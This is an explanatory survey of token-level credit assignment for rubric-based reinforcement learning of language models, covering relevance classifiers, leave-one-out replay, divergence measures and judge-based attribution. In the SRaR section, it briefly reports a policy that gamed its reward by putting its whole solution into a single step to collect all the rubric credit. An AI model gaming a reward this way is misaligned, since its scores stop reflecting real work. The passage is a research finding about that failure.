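Some edits come closer to marking the cause of an error. *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) covers mathematics and question answering, where one wrong step can make all the later ones wrong. Claude 2 uses a reference solution to find the first wrong step, then rewrites the solution from there. A smaller model learns to do the same, and its token probabilities determine the rewards. In a wrong solution, each token's reward is its probability minus 0.5, limited to between −0.1 and 0, so a token with a probability of 0.45 receives −0.05. Words that the smaller model would replace tend to have low probabilities, so they receive most of the penalty.

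A language model can also label words directly. In *Token-level Proximal Policy Optimization for Query Generation* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), Llama 3 70B marked each word of a suggested web search as relevant or irrelevant to the user's earlier searches. The labels apply to words rather than tokens because models split text into tokens differently. One tokenizer might split "relevant" into "re" and "levant" and another into "relev" and "ant", but each piece gets the word's label either way.

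These earlier reward models estimate whether a token is good or bad by a standard fixed during training, such as general preference or factual accuracy. RTT instead gives its classifier the constraint along with the response, and the classifier predicts only which tokens are relevant to that constraint. A separate verifier checks whether the response satisfied it. One classifier can therefore handle many kinds of constraint, and the same token can be relevant to one and irrelevant to another. Because the two steps are separate, an error in the relevance scores puts the reward or penalty on the wrong tokens in the response, whereas an error by the verifier swaps reward and penalty.

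### The labelling rules

A language model writes RTT's labels, one constraint and one response at a time. It first classifies the constraint as *global* if it applies to the response as a whole, or *local* if it concerns particular parts. It then classifies each local constraint by whether it requires or forbids something. The table also includes the compound-interest responses from the bank example, whose rubric forbids digits and requires a friendly tone and the closing phrase "Call us any time."

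| Constraint | Outcome | Tokens with label 1 | In the bank example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Satisfied or violated | All | Every token of A, B, C and D, for the friendly tone |
| Local requirement | Satisfied | The text that fulfils it | The closing phrase in B, C and D |
| Local requirement | Unmet | None | Nothing in A, which lacks the closing phrase |
| Local prohibition | Violated | The offending text | The digits in B and D |
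| Local prohibition | Respected | None | Nothing in A and C, which contain no digits |

The annotating model is instructed to treat tone, language, topic, overall format, word limits and any count or frequency as global constraints. It therefore marks every token for a demand to use the word "savings" at least three times, even though only the occurrences of that word matter. In terms of the earlier distinction, RTT labels the checked text for global constraints and the visible violation for prohibitions. When every token has the same label, RTT gives that constraint uniform credit, so any advantage over a response-level reward has to come from local constraints.

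When a response fails a constraint by leaving something out, it contains no token that can be labelled as the cause. Wu and colleagues had the same difficulty with missing information. Response A breaks only one constraint, by omitting the closing phrase, and RTT labels none of its tokens relevant to that failure. The policy can still learn the phrase from B, C and D, which are rewarded for including it, and RTT also keeps a response-level advantage that can penalise A as a whole.

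If the relevant token is the one that causes a violation, an omission does have a location. Until response A ends, the policy can still write "Call us any time." The token that ends the response removes that possibility, so it is the natural token to penalise. Annotators following RTT's rules do not mark it, because they mark text that the response contains.

When a response obeys a prohibition, such as a ban on digits, no tokens are labelled either, so no token is rewarded for avoiding digits. The token-level signal therefore trains the policy on local requirements only through responses that satisfy them, and on local prohibitions only through responses that violate them.

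### Building the training set

The training data start with 22,656 examples from Tulu 3, a public collection of instructions and answers, and all 16,969 instructions in HIR-16K. Gemini-3-Pro and DeepSeek-V3 wrote responses to the HIR-16K instructions. Strong models satisfy most constraints, so their responses contain few violations to learn from. RTT adds *negatives*, responses intended to break a constraint, in two ways:

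- **Minimal modification.** GPT-5.2 receives a response that satisfies a constraint and makes the smallest change that breaks it, keeping the content, style and length as they were.
- **Constraint omission.** A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, answers the question with one constraint missing from the rubric.

Of the two kinds of negative, minimal modification produces pairs of responses that differ in only a few words, which makes it easy to learn which words matter, but the violations are artificial. Omission produces failures more like those of a policy that has overlooked a requirement. However, it sometimes produces no violation, since most stories don't contain "ride" even when the word is allowed. The labels can still be correct, because the annotating model labels the response based on its text, not on the assumption that it is a failure.

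With the negatives, the set has 62,714 samples. If each source example supplied one ordinary response, about 23,000 of them, or 37%, are negatives.

The annotating model receives the constraint and the response but not the verifier's result, so it must determine whether the response complies and can reach a different result. If it misses a forbidden word, it labels every token 0, and the classifier learns to miss that kind of violation.

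For a partly relevant response, the annotating model quotes the relevant passages exactly, including punctuation and spaces, because the software that searches for them could not locate a paraphrase. The software then gives the tokens inside each quotation the label 1. The instructions also ask for complete phrases or sentences, which lowers the risk that a search for "ride" will also match "pride" but means that the label can cover harmless words next to the offending one.

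### Training the classifier

The classifier starts from a pretrained language model, Qwen3-4B-Base for the two Qwen policies in the experiments and Llama3.2-3B-Base for the Llama policy. Using the same family for the classifier and the policy makes it easier to line up their tokens. An added output layer, the *classification head*, converts the model's internal representation of each token into a probability $p_t$ that the token is relevant. If $l_t$ is the token's label, training minimises the *binary cross-entropy* loss

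$$-\big[\,l_t\log p_t + (1-l_t)\log(1-p_t)\,\big]$$

over the tokens of the responses. A prediction of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the label is 1 and 2.30 if it is 0, so confident mistakes are expensive. To keep the loss low, the classifier has to match the proportion of similar tokens that the annotating model marked. A score of 0.5 therefore means that the annotating model would mark such a token about half of the time. It does not mean that the token has half as much influence on the verdict.

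The classifier's input consists of a short instruction to find the relevant tokens, one constraint and the response, but not the user's question. This input is enough for a constraint such as "use no digits", but without the question the classifier cannot identify which words to mark for a constraint such as "do not repeat the wording of the question".

### Four cases from the paper

*Rubrics to Tokens* illustrates the trained classifier with pairs of responses, one that satisfies a constraint and one that violates it.

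For the all-capitals constraint, the violating response is a 48-word comment on a poem, with nine lower-case words in the middle. The classifier gives every token high relevance, following the rule for global constraints. The 39 words in capitals therefore get as much blame as the nine in lower case, although the violation would be easy to locate here.

For the requirement to start with "My Answer:", relevance in the satisfying response is concentrated on those words. The violating response starts with "Answer:" instead, and its scores are low throughout. These low scores follow the rule for unmet requirements, so even an obvious near miss is not marked as the cause of the violation.

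When the word "ride" is forbidden, a story without it gets scores near zero. In the story about the bike, the scores rise sharply at "ride" and the words around it. The peak does not include the earlier mention of the bike, which may have led the policy to the forbidden word.

**The cause of global warming.** The response has to state that recent warming is mainly due to human emissions of greenhouse gases. The classifier gives high relevance to the sentence that makes this claim and, in the violating response, to a sentence that attributes the warming to the sun.

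The classifier usefully penalizes the sentence about the sun, although the labelling rules give no reason to expect this. A requirement to state a particular fact is local, so no tokens should be marked when it is unmet, as happened with "Answer:". Perhaps the annotating model marked wrong claims in similar training examples, or perhaps the classifier responds to any sentence on the right topic. In either case, the classifier can penalize a failed attempt to meet a requirement about meaning, but two examples are too few to show how often it does.

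### How accurate are the labels and scores?

*Rubrics to Tokens* does not report how accurately the classifier predicts labels on held-out responses, or how often the labels agree with human judgement. It gives only indirect evidence about label quality. A policy trained with these labels scored higher than one trained with labels from a simpler prompt that asked only for the most relevant text. This suggests the rules help, but it does not show how many labels are right.

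*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) checked its labels more directly, by having people rate from 1 to 5 how well errors were marked in model-written solutions. The average was 4.63 for mathematics and science and 4.55 for computer code, although the raters had help from Gemini-3.1-Pro. On code, they rated completeness at 4.69 but accuracy at 4.40, and the paper attributes the lower accuracy score to unclear token boundaries.

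For RTT, *recall*, the share of relevant tokens that the classifier finds, and *precision*, the share of the tokens it marks that are relevant, are more informative than accuracy. If three of a response's 300 tokens are relevant, a classifier that marks nothing is 99% accurate but useless for training. For some hard constraints, researchers could measure both recall and precision without human readers, because a program that finds a forbidden word can also report its position. Ouyang and colleagues dealt with a related imbalance during training by leaving out some tokens, so that neither relevant nor irrelevant words outnumbered the other by more than about three to one.

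The classifier's accuracy may also change during reinforcement learning. Its training set includes every instruction in HIR-16K, which also supplies the prompts for training the policy, so it has been trained on the same constraints. The policies' responses are less like its training examples, many of which came from models much larger than the policies, which have 3 to 7 billion parameters. The responses also change as training proceeds. *TLCR* acknowledges the same weakness in its own classifier, which was trained on a fixed set of responses.

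The paper also does not specify whether the classifier uses text after the token it scores. The models RTT starts from normally process text from left to right, so each token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it. If RTT leaves this unchanged, "Call us any time." would get the same scores whether it ended the response or three more paragraphs followed, even though the extra paragraphs would break the constraint. *TLCR* explicitly limits its classifier to the preceding text, while Wu and colleagues chose a type of model that can use the text on both sides.

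### Computing cost

Scoring tokens adds little computation to reinforcement learning. In a 500-step training run with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the classifier used 117.9 of the 1,511.3 GPU hours, or 7.8%. Generating responses took 1,160.7 hours because the policy has to produce tokens one at a time. The classifier can score all the tokens of a finished response in a single pass, and it doesn't need the computation that updating a model requires.

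The classifier's running time is still close to the 131.6 hours spent updating the policy. This is partly because each input contains only one constraint, so a response to a typical HIR-16K prompt, which has about seven, needs about seven passes. Longer rubrics would increase the running time roughly in proportion. The figures leave out the one-time work of generating the examples, labelling them and training the classifier.

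Li and colleagues criticise RTT for that preparatory work. Their method needs no relevance labels because it estimates relevance from the policy's attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Extracting those weights took 13.45% of each training step in their set-up. This is a larger share than RTT's classifier took, though the two were measured on different tasks and software.

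## Finding relevant tokens by removing a constraint and rescoring the response

RTT needs tens of thousands of labelled examples to train its relevance classifier. *Replay* methods use the policy itself instead. They delete a constraint from the prompt and recompute the policy's predictions for a response it has already written. If the prediction at a token changes a lot, the constraint probably influenced that token, so the method treats it as relevant. Replay needs no labels or second model. Its scores come from the current policy and change with it during training, whereas a fixed classifier may become outdated.

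### Replay step by step

1. The policy writes a response to the original prompt, and the verifier checks each constraint.
2. Software builds a *leave-one-out prompt*, which is the original prompt with exactly one constraint removed.
3. The policy processes the finished response twice, once after each prompt. At every position it computes a probability for each possible next token, but it does not draw one. The response's own token always comes next, so the response text before any given position is identical in both runs.
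4. The method compares the two sets of probabilities at each position. The size of the change is the token's relevance score for that constraint.

Like RTT's classifier, the policy can score a finished response in a single pass, so replay avoids the slow work of generating text.

In the bank example, response C satisfies all three constraints and ends with "Call us any time." The leave-one-out prompt for the closing phrase still asks for a friendly explanation of compound interest without digits, but doesn't mention the phrase. For most of the explanation, the two prompts lead to nearly the same predictions. They diverge after the last sentence of the explanation. Suppose that with the constraint in the prompt, the policy gives "Call" a probability of 0.90 and ending the response 0.08. Without it, "Call" falls to 0.05 and ending rises to 0.80. The constraint clearly matters here. (These probabilities,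 and those in the table below, are invented for illustration.)

### Comparing the probabilities of the written tokens

In July 2026, *CoRT* applied replay to rubrics in its simplest form. It removes all the constraints at once and compares how likely each written token is with and without them. If $q$ is the original prompt and $q_0$ the same prompt without the rubric, the contrast for token $y_t$ is

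$$c_t = \log\pi(y_t\mid q,\,y_{<t}) - \log\pi(y_t\mid q_0,\,y_{<t})$$

*CoRT* converts these contrasts into token weights. It needs only one extra scoring pass per response, however long the rubric is, but it can't separate one constraint from another. For example, Response B ends with the correct closing phrase but uses digits. A contrast computed for the whole rubric can flag both the phrase and the digits without showing which constraint each belongs to.

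*Using Experience Twice* (November 2026) makes the same kind of comparison for agents that work over several turns. It replays each turn separately from saved records, with and without a rubric that the policy proposed, and corrects each token's advantage accordingly. The ratio $w_{i,t}$ in the training objective still uses the original prompt, so the rubric affects only how much credit each token gets, and the policy still learns to respond to the prompt without the rubric.

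### Comparing full distributions

Zhai and colleagues remove one constraint at a time in their method, MRTPO (Multi-Reward-to-Token Policy Optimization), from October 2026. They also compare the probabilities of every possible next token, not only the one in the response. Let $p_t$ be the distribution over next tokens with the full prompt, $p_t^{-k}$ the distribution without constraint $k$, and $m_t$ the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far each distribution lies from that average:

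$$\text{JS}_{k,t} = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,m_t) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(p_t^{-k}\,\|\,m_t), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,m) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{m(v)}$$

The relevance score is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of this divergence after dividing by its largest possible value, $\ln 2$:

$$d_{k,t} = \sqrt{\text{JS}_{k,t}/\ln 2}$$

It is 0 if removing the constraint changes nothing and 1 if the two distributions have no token in common.

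The table gives both measures for the end of response C. To simplify the arithmetic, it groups all tokens except the written one into a single alternative, which can only make the distance smaller. The bottom row is for response A, which omits the phrase. We assume that A matches C word for word up to the end of the explanation and then stops. The rows for "Call" and the end of A therefore describe the same position, and their distances instead count three separate outcomes: "Call", ending the response, and everything else.

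| Token | Probability with the constraint | Probability without it | Log-ratio | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "interest" (after "Compound") | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| "Call" | 0.90 | 0.05 | +2.89 | 0.79 |
| "us" | 0.99 | 0.60 | +0.50 | 0.45 |
| "any" | 0.99 | 0.10 | +2.29 | 0.85 |
| "time" | 0.99 | 0.90 | +0.10 | 0.18 |
| End of response C | 0.99 | 0.80 | +0.21 | 0.29 |
| End of response A | 0.08 | 0.80 | −2.30 | 0.79 |

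Relevance varies within the phrase. "Time" scores low because it is the obvious word after "Call us any", regardless of the prompt. RTT's labels would mark the whole phrase equally, whereas replay puts most of the credit on "Call" and "any", where the policy could easily have produced a different token. The low score on "time" does little harm to learning, because a token with a probability of 0.99 has a very small gradient and training can hardly make it more likely.

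Replay also assigns an omission to a specific token, which RTT's labels do not. A's end token gets a distance of 0.79, the same as "Call" in C, because the two responses are identical up to that point and the distance does not depend on which token comes next. The verifier's verdict then determines the sign, positive for C and negative for A. If a response continued for three more paragraphs after "Call us any time.", the first extra token would get a score of 0.29, the same as the end token in C.

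The log-ratio does depend on the written token, and at this position it is +2.89 for "Call" and −2.30 for the end of A. A method that gave more weight to higher log-ratios would put the least weight on the token that broke the constraint. Taking the absolute value would avoid this problem, but it would still miss some changes because, as Zhai and colleagues point out, probability can move between competing tokens while the written token's probability stays the same. Suppose the policy has written "The bank pays" and is equally likely to continue with "about" or a number. The number is "five" with the ban on digits and "5" without it. If the policy writes "about", the log-ratio is 0, but the distance is 0.71 because the ban changed the alternatives.

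Because of that sensitivity, replay can reward the policy for obeying the ban when it writes "five", which RTT's labels cannot do. But "about" gets just as much credit in the same position, even though the ban made it no likelier, because the Jensen-Shannon distance scores the position and not the token that fills it.

In *CoCA*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared several measures on questions about medicine and science, using a judge model to grade responses against rubrics. The average score over seven benchmarks was 64.5% with Jensen-Shannon divergence, 60.3% with uniform credit, and 54.2% with the log-ratio of the written token. Kullback-Leibler divergence, which also compares full distributions, scored 59.2% in one direction and 61.7% in the other, so using the full distribution is not enough to outperform uniform credit.

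The gap between the log-ratio and Jensen-Shannon divergence may be partly due to scale. Token weights in *CoCA* grow exponentially with the score, and Jensen-Shannon divergence has an upper limit, while the log-ratio does not. At the strength Zhu and colleagues used for medicine, a token scored with Jensen-Shannon divergence can get at most 32 times the weight of an unaffected one. With the log-ratio at the same strength, "Call" would get nearly two million times the weight, and so practically all the credit in the response. A capped log-ratio might do considerably better.

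### Removing a constraint or adding one

Zhu and colleagues also build their prompt pairs differently. In their data the user asks only a question and only the judge uses the rubric, so they start from the bare question and add one criterion at a time. Zhai and colleagues avoid this comparison because it also measures how the policy reacts to extra text in the prompt. When the verifier's information is not in the prompt, as in their experiments on database queries, they first append the information for all the rewards, then remove one piece at a time. When the prompt already contains it, as with user constraints, they remove one constraint at a time from the original prompt. For one training prompt about balanced diets for athletes, the leave-one-out prompt drops the demand to finish with "Is there anything else I can help with?" and keeps the other constraints.

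Removing a constraint can miss relevant tokens when constraints overlap. If a rubric contains both "use no digits" and "write every number in words", deleting either one leaves the other in force. The model's predictions barely change, so both constraints look irrelevant to the words "five per cent". Adding one constraint at a time to a prompt with no constraints would detect the effect of both.

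Both approaches depend on the policy responding to the constraint. If a weak model ignores the requirement for a closing phrase, removing it changes almost nothing, and the small distances are mostly noise. MRTPO makes this worse because it compares each token's distance with the response's average, so even tiny differences can determine where the credit goes. Replay therefore works best on constraints that the policy already responds to but doesn't reliably satisfy.

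### A forerunner based on confidence

The idea of comparing predictions under a full and a reduced instruction predates these methods. *MuSC* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, ACL 2025) used it for *preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the chosen one over the rejected one. MuSC drops some constraints from an instruction and uses the model's answer to the reduced version as the rejected response, with the answer to the full instruction as the chosen one.

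Huang and colleagues weight tokens using the *entropy* of the next-token distribution, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and low when it is concentrated on a few. In a chosen response, a token's weight is its entropy under the full instruction divided by its entropy under the reduced one. In a rejected response, they invert the ratio. They cap all weights at 2. A token whose entropy is low only under the full instruction therefore gets less weight in a chosen response and more in a rejected one. MRTPO, by contrast, gives constraint-dependent tokens more weight whether the verdict is good or bad. Huang and colleagues want training to concentrate on tokens that fit the constraints poorly, and they take low entropy as a sign that a token already fits.

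Entropy can stay the same even when the model's most likely token changes. If the model had a 99% probability of writing "Call" with the constraint and a 99% probability of stopping without it, the two entropies would be equal and the weight would be 1, but the Jensen-Shannon distance would be 0.96.

Entropy nevertheless did slightly better than the alternatives in their test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On the benchmark CFBench, the model followed 34% of instructions completely with entropy weights, 32% with weights based on the probability of the written token, and 31% with weights based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the full distributions. Plain entropy, without the comparison with the reduced instruction, gave 28%. Comparing the prompts therefore helped, but measuring the distance between full distributions was not the best way to do it in this test. The test used preference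 optimisation, so the ranking may not carry over to GRPO.

### Where the distance falls

The main evidence that replay finds the right tokens comes from constraints whose checking program reads a known part of the response. For example, a program that checks for a closing phrase reads only the end. Zhai and colleagues took 192 responses to HIR-16K prompts from each of two models, removed one constraint at a time, and measured what share of the total distance fell on the part the program reads. With uniform credit, a part with 4% of the tokens would get 4% of the credit.

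| Constraint | Qwen2.5-7B: share of distance | Share of tokens | Qwen3-4B: share of distance | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing phrase | 39.6% | 4.4% | 41.4% | 4.0% |
| Title | 24.5% | 3.2% | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| Quotation marks | 12.3% | 1.1% | 19.6% | 1.1% |
| Keyword | 8.6% | 2.7% | 10.2% | 3.1% |
| Postscript | 34.3% | 14.2% | 41.8% | 15.5% |
| Bullet lines | 89.4% | 86.3% | 68.8% | 45.7% |
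| All satisfied constraints | 27.6% | 10.1% | 33.0% | 11.7% |
| All violated constraints | 17.7% | 9.5% | 7.4% | 1.4% |

(The rows for individual constraints cover only responses that satisfy them.)

Across all satisfied constraints, about 30% of the distance falls on roughly a tenth of the text. Quotation marks receive the most relative to their length. Their share of the distance is 11 times their share of the tokens for Qwen2.5-7B and 17 times for Qwen3-4B. For closing phrases, the ratio is nine to ten. Bullet lines receive barely more than they would under uniform credit for Qwen2.5-7B, but they could not receive much more because they make up 86% of the response. For Qwen3-4B, they make up less than half of the response, and the ratio is still only one and a half.

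When a response violates a constraint, high distances appear where the missing content belongs. For example, if the response should be in quotation marks but isn't, the opening token receives a high score. This matches the prediction from response A. The distances for different constraints on the same response are also only weakly correlated, so replay does more than find tokens that react to any change in the prompt.

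Even so, about 70% of the distance for a satisfied constraint falls outside the part that the program reads, and for keywords the figure is about 90%. Some of this may be useful, because a policy that has to include a keyword may steer an earlier sentence towards it, and those earlier words help cause the success. The rest is probably background, since almost any change to a prompt shifts the predictions a little everywhere. The test can't distinguish the two, but deleting an irrelevant sentence of the same length from the prompt would show how large the background is.

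Xia, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a related kind of rescoring in *CriPO*. They show the policy its own response together with criteria that no response in the group met, ask for a revision, and measure how the predictions for the original text change. In an early batch of medical questions, 34.6% of the tokens accounted for 95% of the total divergence between the two sets of predictions. Xia and colleagues attribute the small changes at the other tokens mainly to the altered prompt and exclude them from training.

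Outside instruction following, replay can locate factual mistakes. In one of the database examples from Zhai and colleagues, the response reads from a nonexistent table, "telefone", instead of "phone". When they remove the database's error message, the prediction changes most at "telefone". Across such queries, 80% of the distance for a reward falls on 26% to 29% of the tokens. When a model calls software tools, it falls on 13% to 15%. The distance for a correct tool call falls mostly on the reasoning that selects the tool. Function names and punctuation, which correct and incorrect calls have in common, get only about a fifth of their share.

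Zhu and colleagues show a similar pattern for a criterion about meaning. In a medical answer, the recommendation to see a doctor and its conditions score high for the criterion on when to see one, while general advice on care scores much lower. This is a single example, and soft constraints still lack a test like the one with 192 responses.

### A test with swapped words

Blair and Larson (2025) tested localisation in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* because they wanted to draft statements that a group of people could accept, and needed to know which words each person's views affected. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a short user profile, such as "morning", and compared its predictions with those under an empty profile. They then scored two versions of a text that differed in one or two words, with the speaker going to have spaghetti in one and pancakes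 in the other.

For each token, they computed the log-ratio between the two profiles, $\Delta L$, and then the difference between the versions:

$$D_j = \lvert\Delta L_{\text{spaghetti}}(j) - \Delta L_{\text{pancakes}}(j)\rvert$$

The largest values fell on the swapped words. The score for spaghetti and pancakes was 4.26 standard deviations above the mean for the text. On the same scale, swapping chicken for tofu for a vegetarian profile gave 2.69, and swapping "less" for "more" before "strict" for a supporter of stricter gun laws gave 2.09. Another model, Gemma 2 9B, showed the same pattern.

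This evidence is weaker than it appears, because both versions contain the same tokens in the same context before the swapped word, so $D_j$ is exactly zero there. The test therefore shows only that the effect does not spread much to later text, such as the sentence about ordering the food by phone. Replay needs a profile that stays small over the rest of an ordinary response, which the test does not establish.

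### Does replay find surface wording?

He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, argue that a large change in prediction is a poor guide to a token's importance. They sampled four solutions to each of 100 mathematics questions and rescored all 400 solutions with two additional prompts. One described the solution as correct and its reasoning as "brilliant, flawless, rigorous". The other described the solution as wrong and its reasoning as "fundamentally broken". If the changes in prediction reflected which steps were good or bad, the two prompts should have produced changes in opposite directions.

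The scores of 82% to 85% of tokens hardly changed under either the praise or the blame prompt, and 8% to 10% changed under both. Of the tokens that changed under both, 91% to 96% moved in the same direction. The words whose scores changed most often were "The", "But", "So", "Let", "Wait" and "Therefore". Digits, equals signs and plus signs, which carry the calculation, were among the tokens whose scores most often stayed about the same. He, Wu and Wang conclude that large changes mark interchangeable wording. Their method therefore gives the most sensitive tokens up to 20% less credit before rescaling, and it outperformed GRPO on mathematics.

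The finding about direction is mainly a problem for methods that train the policy to copy the changed predictions. It does not apply to MRTPO or *CoCA*, which use only the size of the change and take the sign from the verifier. The finding about size does apply to both methods, because they give more credit to sensitive tokens, while He, Wu and Wang give those tokens less.

Part of the conflict comes from the task. Praise for a whole solution contains no information about any particular step, so it gives the policy little basis for changing its prediction of a digit. A constraint such as "finish with this exact phrase" names the text it requires, so removing it changes the predictions for that text. Digits in a worked solution also tend to follow from what comes before. After "3 + 4 =", the policy will predict 7 under praise or blame, just as it will predict "time" after "Call us any". Such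 a token can be important even if its prediction changes little, because the context already determines it.

But the difference in tasks does not fully explain the results. He, Wu and Wang reached the same conclusions when they repeated the experiment with correct and incorrect reference solutions in the prompt, which contain specific information about the steps. The pattern also appears outside mathematics. In another part of *CriPO*, Xia and colleagues ask the policy to revise a medical answer by removing the content that satisfies certain criteria, and then locate the tokens to which the revising policy gives a probability below 10%. Of these 8,497 tokens, 44.3% were formatting and punctuation, 17.1% were connectors such as "and" or "However", and only 21.5% were medical or other meaningful content.

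These proportions are hard to interpret without knowing how common each kind of token is in the answers as a whole, but they have a plausible explanation. If the policy is more likely to omit a sentence than include it, the probability falls most where the sentence begins, often at a line break or bullet. Once the replay has forced the policy past that point, the rest of the sentence becomes likely again. The punctuation then marks the choice to include the content, and Xia and colleagues suggest that protecting those tokens can preserve the passage that follows.

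Experimental results on extra credit are also less one-sided than the argument about wording. When He, Wu and Wang gave sensitive tokens slightly more credit instead of less, the policy still outperformed ordinary GRPO, though by a smaller margin. Large adjustments in either direction were harmful. *Beyond Entropy*, also from July 2026, reports the opposite finding about the signal itself. It finds that disagreement between predictions made with and without a reference answer reliably indicates whether a token is correct.

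For constraints that specify particular text or its position, the localisation figures are more direct evidence than results from mathematics, and they support replay. The objection is more serious for soft constraints such as "keep a friendly tone". If removing that constraint mostly changes the predictions for openers such as "So" and "Well", replay would reward those words and neglect the rest of what makes the tone friendly.

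### Cost and the problem of length

Zhai and colleagues found that a training step took 10% to 20% longer with MRTPO than with GDPO on the same hardware. A rubric with ten constraints could require eleven passes per response, one with the full prompt and one with each leave-one-out prompt. But MRTPO skips a constraint if every response in the group satisfies it or every response violates it, since there is then no advantage to distribute. Over all of training, it replayed only 12% to 21% of the possible response-reward pairs. Zhu and colleagues limit the computation more directly by replaying at most two criteria per response, choosing those on which the response differs most from its group. Including all the criteria raised their average scores by only 0.5 points in medicine and 0.3 in science.

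Replay also needs constraint text to delete. Zhai and colleagues note that a reward for response length with no accompanying text doesn't provide any, so its advantage has to stay uniform across tokens. A word limit stated in the prompt is a less clear case, since replay can delete it like any other constraint. The largest changes might then fall at the ends of sentences, where the policy either stops or continues, and those would be sensible places for the credit. But their localisation results don't include length limits, so whether replay finds those places is unknown.

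## Getting token credit from the judge or reward model

RTT trains a classifier to find relevant tokens, and replay uses the policy's own predictions to find them. A third approach uses the model that scored the response. A judge can quote the text that supports its verdict, or software can calculate how much each token contributed to the verdict. This approach is most useful for soft constraints, because a program that checks a hard constraint can often report where the violation is. The main methods have results on visual, mathematical, coding, medical and scientific questions, but none on instruction-following benchmarks.

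### Quoting a sentence

*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, August 2026) trains a model to answer questions about images. Each question has a rubric of about seven items. Most items check whether the answer matches the image or reasons correctly from it, and 12% check whether it follows instructions, such as using the required format. A judge model receives the response and one item, then returns a verdict of 0 or 1 and the sentence from the response that supports it. Software searches the response for that sentence, allowing for small copying errors.

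The item's advantage then applies to every token up to the end of the matched sentence. Let $z(s_j)$ be the verdict on item $j$ after normalisation across the group, $\rho_j$ the item's share of the total weight, and $t_j$ the position where the matched sentence ends. The advantage of token $t$ is

$$A_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,z(\text{answer}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j:\ t\le t_j}\rho_j\,z(s_j)$$

The first term depends on whether the final answer is correct, and it is the same for the whole response.

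The policy-gradient identity explains why crediting the prefix makes more sense than crediting the quoted sentence alone. A token can influence only the text that follows it. If the quoted sentence settles the verdict, later tokens cannot change it, so crediting them only adds noise. Earlier tokens may have led to the sentence, just as introducing a bike made "ride" more likely. This reasoning fails if the sentence does not settle the verdict. For example, a response can avoid digits until its last line and then use one, so a pass on "use no digits" should credit the whole response, whichever sentence the judge quotes.

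Suppose response D in the bank example consists of a sentence with digits, a curt sentence and the closing phrase, and the judge quotes each for the matching constraint. The table uses the normalised verdicts from the GDPO example (−1, −1.73 and +0.58), with equal weights and no answer term.

| Part of response D | GDPO (whole response) | Quoted sentence only | Prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence with digits | −2.15 | −1.00 | −2.15 |
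| Curt sentence | −2.15 | −1.73 | −1.15 |
| Closing phrase | −2.15 | +0.58 | +0.58 |

With prefixes, D's correct ending gets a positive value. The first sentence gets the same value as under GDPO, because it comes before all the other evidence. Tian and colleagues call the method a coarse heuristic for this reason. For a constraint on the last sentence, such as the closing phrase, prefix credit is the same as uniform credit.

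If the software finds no reliable match, it applies the item's advantage to the whole response. This is a reasonable default for an omission, such as the missing phrase in response A.

The experiment gives little evidence that location matters. Average accuracy on four visual benchmarks was 66.25% when the reward depended only on the answer, 67.74% with the rubric added as a response-level reward, and 68.04% with prefixes. Most of the gain came from adding the rubric. The prefix version also normalises each item separately, so the remaining 0.30 points are not due to location alone, as Tian and colleagues point out.

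### Naming a step

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (May 2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, ask the judge for a step number instead of a quotation. In their method, SRaR (Step-wise Rubrics as Rewards), the policy solves mathematics problems in numbered steps. They first measured how often uniform credit rewards wrong steps or penalizes right ones. In 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, 18.2% of the steps in solutions with a correct answer were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with an incorrect answer were right.

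Each problem has a rubric of expected steps, common mistakes and optional insights. For each item, the judge decides whether the solution contains it and which step it belongs to. Expected steps and insights add to that step's reward, and mistakes subtract from it. SRaR normalises each step's reward against the step with the same number in other responses to the problem, which assumes that these steps do comparable work. Every token in the step receives this normalised reward in addition to the usual GRPO advantage for a correct answer.

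This experiment is a better test of whether the location of credit matters than the one with images, because the baseline, Rubrics as Rewards (RaR), uses the same rubrics and judge but gives each response a single score. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 72.53% with SRaR and 68.96% with RaR for Qwen3-8B, and 75.81% and 73.06% for Qwen3-32B. Xie and colleagues also merged the answer and rubric rewards into one score but still applied it only to the steps with rubric verdicts. Qwen3-8B then reached 72.06%, so most of the gain does not depend on keeping the two rewards separate. On four coding benchmarks, SRaR beat RaR by 0.2 to 1.5 points.

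Normalising by step was essential. Without it, accuracy fell to 56.76% because the policy learned to put its whole solution into one step, which then received all the rubric's rewards.

SRaR deliberately excludes formatting and output structure from its rubrics, so these results provide little evidence about user constraints. An explanation of compound interest also has no numbered steps, although its paragraphs might serve the same purpose.

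### Differentiating the verdict

Gradient attribution does not require the judge to explain anything. It calculates how sensitive the verdict is to each token. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, apply it to rubrics for open-ended medical and scientific questions. Their method, from February 2026, uses a frozen copy of the initial policy as the judge, so both models split text into the same tokens. It works as follows:

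1. The judge receives the question $x$, the response $o$ and one criterion $c$, and outputs a verdict $z$, either "true" or "false".
2. Each response token enters the judge as an *embedding*, a list of numbers $e_t$. A single backward pass through the judge gives the gradient of the verdict's log-probability with respect to every embedding:
$$g_t = \nabla_{e_t}\log p_{\text{judge}}(z\mid x,o,c)$$
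3. The inner product $b_t = g_t\cdot e_t$ estimates how much the token raised the verdict's log-probability.
4. A softmax turns these scores into shares that add up to 1, and a temperature $\tau$ controls how concentrated they are:
$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{b_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{b_k/\tau}}$$
5. Each token's reward $r_t$ is its share of the reward for the criterion. Its *return* is its own reward plus the rewards of all later tokens. The method normalises these returns over all the tokens in the group to get advantages.

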